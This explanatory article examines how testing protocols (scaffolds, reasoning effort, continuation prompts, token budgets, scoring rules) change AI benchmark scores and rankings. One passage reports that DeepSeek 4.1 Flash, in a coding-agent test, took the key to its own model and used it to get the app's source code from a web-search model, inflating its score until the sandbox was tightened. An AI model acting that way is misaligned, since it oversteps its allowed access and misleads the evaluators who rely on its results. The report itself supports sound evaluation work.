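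François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer were acceptable, but scaffolds built for the benchmark were not. According to The Decoder, he said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize has since tested the settings itself. ARC Prize now defines two scaffolds and reports their results separately. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both, at six levels of effort:

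| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score in each column, so it compares maximum effort with high effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from about 36 to 81 points. With the standard scaffold, more effort generally raised scores a lot, although the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. When the model's reasoning was preserved, effort made almost no difference, partly because scores were already close to 100%.

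The effect of one setting can depend on another. GPT-6 Astra appears to need a lot of reasoning on these games when tested only with the standard scaffold, but hardly any when tested only with the Provider Adapter. Similarly, a continuation prompt may do little for a model that has lost its earlier reasoning.

A prompt chosen to suit one developer's model can also make scores hard to compare. In July 2025 MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, ran Grok 4 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems required proofs, but Grok 4 often wrote only a final answer. Its developer, xAI, found that a short prompt used in the model's training made it write much longer answers, and MathArena ran the test again with that prompt. The score rose from 12% to 21%. Epoch AI points out that all of Grok 4's marks were partial credit, with no more than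 three of seven points on any attempt, and that the new score was no longer directly comparable with those of other models. The prompt got Grok 4 to show more of its work, but there is little sign that it helped the model solve any of the problems.

### Default and maximum effort on the same 20 tasks

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, September 2026) tested many current models as coding agents on 20 requests for new features in a web application called Fizzy. Each model tried every task three times at its default effort and three times at the highest effort tested, for 60 runs at each level.

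| Model | Default effort | Highest effort | Cost of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% | $150, then $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% | $548, then $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% | $175, then $191 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% | $591, then $902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% | $45, then $221 |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% | 17% | $254, then $395 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12% | 17% | $23, then $33 |
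| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10% | 20% | $158, then $782 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% | $1.69, then $29 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 3 points to 21. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 10 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at default effort and 5 points behind it at the highest effort.

With 60 runs per score, much of this could be chance. The 95% intervals given here are rough, because they treat all runs as independent, and three attempts at the same task aren't. Astra's gain of 18 points has an interval from about 1 to 35. Fable's score didn't change, but its interval extends about 16 points either way, so Fable could have a real gain that this test missed. The interval for the difference between Astra's and Fable's gains includes zero. Sol and Gemini changed places, but neither gap between them is larger than its margin of about 15 points, so this is weak evidence that effort would reorder them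 on other tasks.

GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0 successes at default effort to 16 at maximum effort, which is too large a change to put down to chance. At default effort, Luna took 19 steps and 3 minutes per run, and Kryukov and colleagues describe it as guessing. At maximum effort, it took 90 steps and 19 minutes and ran the test suite five times as often. Luna had been stopping far too early, and the higher setting made it work longer without a follow-up message.

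The details also support the finding that extra effort did little for Fable. Its typical run lengthened from 23 minutes to 45, but it failed the same tasks on the same check. Gemini likewise kept failing at the same points on 16 of the 20 tasks. The three successes it lost were on tasks it had previously solved in only two of three attempts, so the losses look more like luck than harm from extra reasoning.

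Effort settings are not equivalent across models. Kryukov and colleagues found that the highest setting raised reasoning tokens per step about three to eight times for OpenAI's models, but by about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Gemini's result is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of more reasoning. The default setting is medium for OpenAI's models, high for Claude, and the maximum for two other models in the test, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3.

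The score gap between Astra and Fable is larger when they are matched by time or cost than when both run at their default settings. Astra at maximum effort scored 53%, taking 24 minutes per run and costing $398 in all, while Fable at its default scored 32%, taking 23 minutes per run and costing $548.

These results show that the testing protocol affects some models' scores more than others'. But they don't predict which model would gain more from a continuation prompt, which is a different change from raising the effort setting. Astra might gain little from being asked to continue after a run at maximum effort, because it has already used the extra reasoning. Fable might gain from a message that pointed it to a different approach, even though more reasoning along the same lines led to the same failures.

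When a model scores higher with more effort, evaluators also need to check how it got the score. At maximum effort, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first solved 22 of 60 runs, which would have put it in second place. Kryukov and colleagues then read the transcripts and found that the agent had taken the key that connected it to its own model and used it to ask a web-search model for Fizzy's source code. It did this in 22 runs, including 14 of the 22 it solved. After the researchers put the key out of reach and tightened the sandbox, DeepSeek solved 10 of 60.

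## What a fair comparison between models has to fix

A continuation prompt can change which of two models scores higher. In an invented example, models A and B each answer 100 questions. The tester then asks both to continue once on every question, without telling them which answers were right.

| | First answer right | Repairs | Losses | Last answer right | Either answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
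| Model A | 50 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Model B | 46 | 11 | 1 | 56 | 57 |

A leads by four points on first answers, but B leads by four on last answers. If a question counts as correct when either answer is right, A leads again, because it keeps credit for the eight questions it got right at first and wrong at the end.

The gap is also misleading if only one model is prompted to continue. Suppose B's developer prompts B to continue and compares the result with A's ordinary score from a leaderboard. B then leads by 56 to 50, two points more than when both continue. If A's developer does the reverse, A leads by 52 to 46. Every score is accurate, but the two comparisons differ by 12 points because each puts a different model ahead by 6.

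### What "the same protocol" can mean

Suppose A usually stops after 20,000 tokens and B after 100,000, and each continuation is about as long as the model's first attempt. With one continuation each, A writes 40,000 tokens and B writes 200,000. The tester could instead let both models write 200,000 tokens, but A would receive nine continuation prompts and B only one. A's score after nine continuations could be higher or lower than 52. A might also start repeating its answer long before the ninth, as most models did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment.

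The result also depends on which tokens the tester counts. If the budget includes the earlier text fed back in each time a model resumes, a limit of 300,000 tokens allows B one continuation and A four. If the tester instead spends the same amount of money on each model, and A's tokens cost five times as much as B's, each model gets one continuation. A tester could therefore give A one, four or nine continuations to B's one, and in each case truthfully say that both models had the same protocol.

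Some testers set a different output limit for each model. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a test of scientific programming, allowed Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 8,192 tokens and Gemini 3 Pro Preview up to 65,536. The default limits were lower, but the benchmark's developers chose them to be large enough for every task. Unequal limits do little harm if no model reaches them, so the tester should report how many runs reached their limit.

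Methods with the same output limit may not use the same amount of output either. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed two methods four times the output allowed for a single answer. In one, the model wrote three programs and chose among them. In the other, it reviewed a single program and revised it if necessary. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, choosing among three programs cost 7.7 cents per problem and reviewing one cost 1.7 cents, presumably because a review run ended as soon as the model approved its own program.

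### Ordinary use, equal cost and the most a model can do

The right protocol depends on what the comparison is for. Someone choosing a model for everyday work needs to know how it performs with default settings and the software people normally use, so the tester should send continuation prompts only as often as users or their software do, and score the last answer.

In the example, if users ask the models to continue on a randomly chosen share s of questions, A scores 50 + 2s and B scores 46 + 10s. The scores are equal when s is one half, so B is better only for people who ask more than half the time. But people who can check an answer, for example by running a program, would ask a model to continue only after a wrong one. If the models responded as before, A would score 60 for those users and B would score 57.

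For a comparison at equal cost, the tester sets an amount of money per question and looks for the best way to spend it on each model. Yang and colleagues charged for every call to a model, including those that reviewed answers or chose among them. They compared five cheaper models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered only once. These are some of their results on 60 competition mathematics problems:

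| Model and method | Problems right | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | 10.3 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | 5.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, review and revise | 80.0% | 9.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, choose among three answers | 86.7% | 17.6 cents |
| GLM-5, one answer | 65.0% | 17.5 cents |

Extra computation helped DeepSeek, but its most accurate method cost more than a single answer from Opus and solved fewer problems. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, that method would cost slightly less than Opus but still be eight points less accurate. The price per token is a poor guide to the price of an answer. GLM-5's output tokens cost less than a sixth as much as Opus's, but a single answer cost more because GLM-5 used so many more of them.

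DeepSeek was a better buy than Opus on 100 programming problems, where it solved 99% with one answer at 1.3 cents each and Opus solved 93% at 2.8 cents. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, adding a review after every two steps raised DeepSeek's cost from 2.0 to 3.0 cents but lowered its score from 48.7% to 34.4%. Each model attempted each problem only once per method, so small differences, such as the two mathematics problems DeepSeek gained by revising its answers, may be chance.

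Safety testers need to know the most a model can be brought to do, for example, to decide whether it is capable enough at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, to need stronger safeguards. If the threshold for those safeguards were 55 in the example, both models would fall below it on their first answers, but B would pass it after one continuation. A's lead on first answers doesn't matter here, because the tester compares each model with the threshold rather than with the other model.

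An attacker wouldn't stop after one failed attempt, so safety testers should allow large token budgets and try several methods. Correctness feedback is realistic here if the attacker can see whether an attack worked. Even very large budgets may give only a lower bound on what a model can do. On 71 hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. They add that scores at small budgets also matter because those scores indicate what people with few resources could do.

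### What to decide in advance and publish

Whatever the aim, testers should fix the following settings before they see any scores, and publish them with the results. The last column describes a possible test of model B.

| Setting | What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | What ends a run, and what happens if the model gives up or reaches a limit | The run ends after the second answer; at the limit, the model must answer |
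| Messages | The exact text and when the scaffold sends it, including automatic defaults | "Continue working on this problem, then submit a final answer," after every first answer |
| Continuations | The number allowed and the number used | One allowed, one used |
| Feedback | Anything the model learns about its answer | None |
| Tokens | The limit, what counts towards it and how much each model used | 300,000, including text taken in again; 290,000 used on average |
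| Compaction | When it happens, and which earlier reasoning remains | No compaction; all reasoning kept |
| Tools and scaffold | Names, versions and reasoning effort | Python, a named version of Inspect, high effort |
| Scoring rule | Which answer counts, and how missing answers and technical failures count | Last answer; the first stands if the second is missing |
| Repeated runs | Runs per question, how the tester combines them, and the uncertainty | Five per question, averaged, with a 95% interval |

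The tester should also publish the numbers of repairs and losses, preferably with the result for each question. Readers could then work out the score under a different scoring rule.

The rule for scoring missing answers can decide whether extra computation seems to help. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, the five cheaper models together solved 419 of 500 problems with one answer each. When each model wrote three programs and chose among them, they solved only 376, a loss of 8.6 percentage points. But the scaffold had marked a problem as failed whenever the model did not return a usable choice, even if it had already written a correct program. Keeping the first available program in those cases, with the same programs and at the same cost, raised the total from 376 to 437, a gain of 3.6 points over answering once. Choosing by the sample tests that came with each problem, instead of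 asking the model to choose, raised the total to 453.

A continuation test can go wrong in the same way if the scaffold discards a correct first answer and the model runs out of tokens before giving a second.

### What the UK AI Security Institute recommends

McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations. Testers should report scores over a range of budgets instead of at a single one. They should treat choices such as feedback and repeated submissions as part of the test, and explain why they made them. When they track progress between generations of models, they should use the same protocol and the same wide range of budgets, or explicitly account for any differences.

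Reporting scores at a range of budgets would show where the ranking of A and B reverses, and would make it harder to draw a conclusion that holds at only one budget. In the institute's data, ten short runs began to beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on FrontierMath only at 9 to 10 million. A tester who compared the two methods only at 1 million tokens would favor the short runs on Humanity's Last Exam and the long run on FrontierMath.

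Where possible, McFadyen and colleagues also want testers to separate three sources of a higher score: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two of the model's five runs solved it. By this measure, newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. The same distinction would help when reporting the effects of continuation, because correcting an answer to a question the model usually gets right on its first attempt is less impressive than solving one it has never solved.

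The recommendations don't specify which answer should count. The institute's any-answer curves would put A ahead of B in the example, so testers should add a second curve based on the latest answer. The recommendations also don't cover the wording of continuation prompts, although the institute's paper gives its own wording in full.

### What Artificial Analysis and METR standardise

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the rules for an index that combines nine tests. Each model attempts each task one to five times, without building on earlier attempts. In HLE-Diamond, the model answers once without tools. In the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, every model uses the same open-source scaffold, mini-swe-agent, for up to 500 steps without compaction. The limits in other tests range from 50 turns to 1,000 steps.

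These rules make first attempts fairly comparable, but they don't equalise computation, because each reasoning model has its own maximum output length. Artificial Analysis says it mostly uses mini-swe-agent's default settings and prompts, so readers have to check that program to find out what happens when a model stops without finishing.

AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects in the index, lets the model abandon a task that it considers impossible. The prompt includes a warning about this option: "Do not use it to escape difficulty." Every model receives this warning, but it may help most with models that give up easily. Publishing how often each model abandoned a task would help readers judge this.

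Artificial Analysis also avoids developers' built-in features for reading documents, so that it compares the models rather than the products around them. This is reasonable for that purpose, but a customer who uses those features may get different results.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, standardises the procedure for choosing a scaffold instead of using the same scaffold for every model. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

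METR's results also show why a fair comparison has to fix the statistical method as well as the scoring rule. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' results by up to 35%. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can repeat these calculations.

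Neither Artificial Analysis nor METR reports a second score after a continuation prompt, so their results could not reveal a reversal like the one between A and B.

### Objections to a single standard

A uniform scaffold or prompt may suit one developer's models better than another's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives some evidence of this. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, so Sonnet's horizon went from 1.3 to 2.1 times o3's. These estimates are very uncertain, but o3's task scores were significantly higher with the old software. On METR's larger set of tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with both.

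A shared protocol can also fail completely for some models. In Yang and colleagues' test with apps, MiniMax M2.5 completed 11.9% of tasks when working normally, but none when it first had to draft four plans and choose one. At least one stage of the procedure failed on up to 159 of the 160 tasks, so the score mainly reflected trouble with the format. Three of the five cheaper models couldn't attempt the review-and-revise method because their context windows were too small for the budgets it used.

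But scaffolds designed for particular models aren't always better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither developer's coding agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The best answer to the objection is to test both ways and publish the results separately, as ARC Prize does with its two scaffolds. Testers can also choose several neutral wordings of the continuation prompt in advance and report whether the ranking changes with the wording.

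Tuning the settings for each model has the opposite problem, because the model whose testers tried hardest may win. Some of its advantage would be luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on a small set of practice questions, and chance typically moves each score by 5 points. The highest-scoring prompt will appear about 9 points better than the average one.

Separate test questions remove that false gain, and METR's practice tasks do this. To equalize effort too, a benchmark could allow every model the same number of trial settings and the same amount of money on the practice questions, then fix the settings before the real test. This still isn't perfectly fair, since developers know their own models better than outsiders do, but letting each developer suggest some of the settings would help.

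Long runs are also expensive. If Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond five times and used 5 million tokens per attempt, it would process 25 billion tokens. Even at the lower input price of $4 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 before discounts. Most runs would end much earlier, but the cost could still put off independent testers. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warns that as testing becomes more expensive, fewer labs are likely to check developers' results.

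Testers can save money by choosing a random sample of questions in advance and continuing only on those. They would still take first-answer scores from the full benchmark. In the example, B gained eight points more than A. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 19 points, assuming the two models' answers change independently. With 300 questions and the same proportions, it runs from about 2 to 14. A single long run can also provide scores at every smaller budget, as long as the model isn't told the limit and so doesn't plan around it.

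Finally, many users never ask a model to continue, so the default score should remain the main one. The extended score can appear beside it under its own label, giving 50 and 52 for A and 46 and 56 for B. The extended score is useful to people whose software sends continuation prompts automatically, and to safety testers, who have to consider the most persistent user as well as the typical one.
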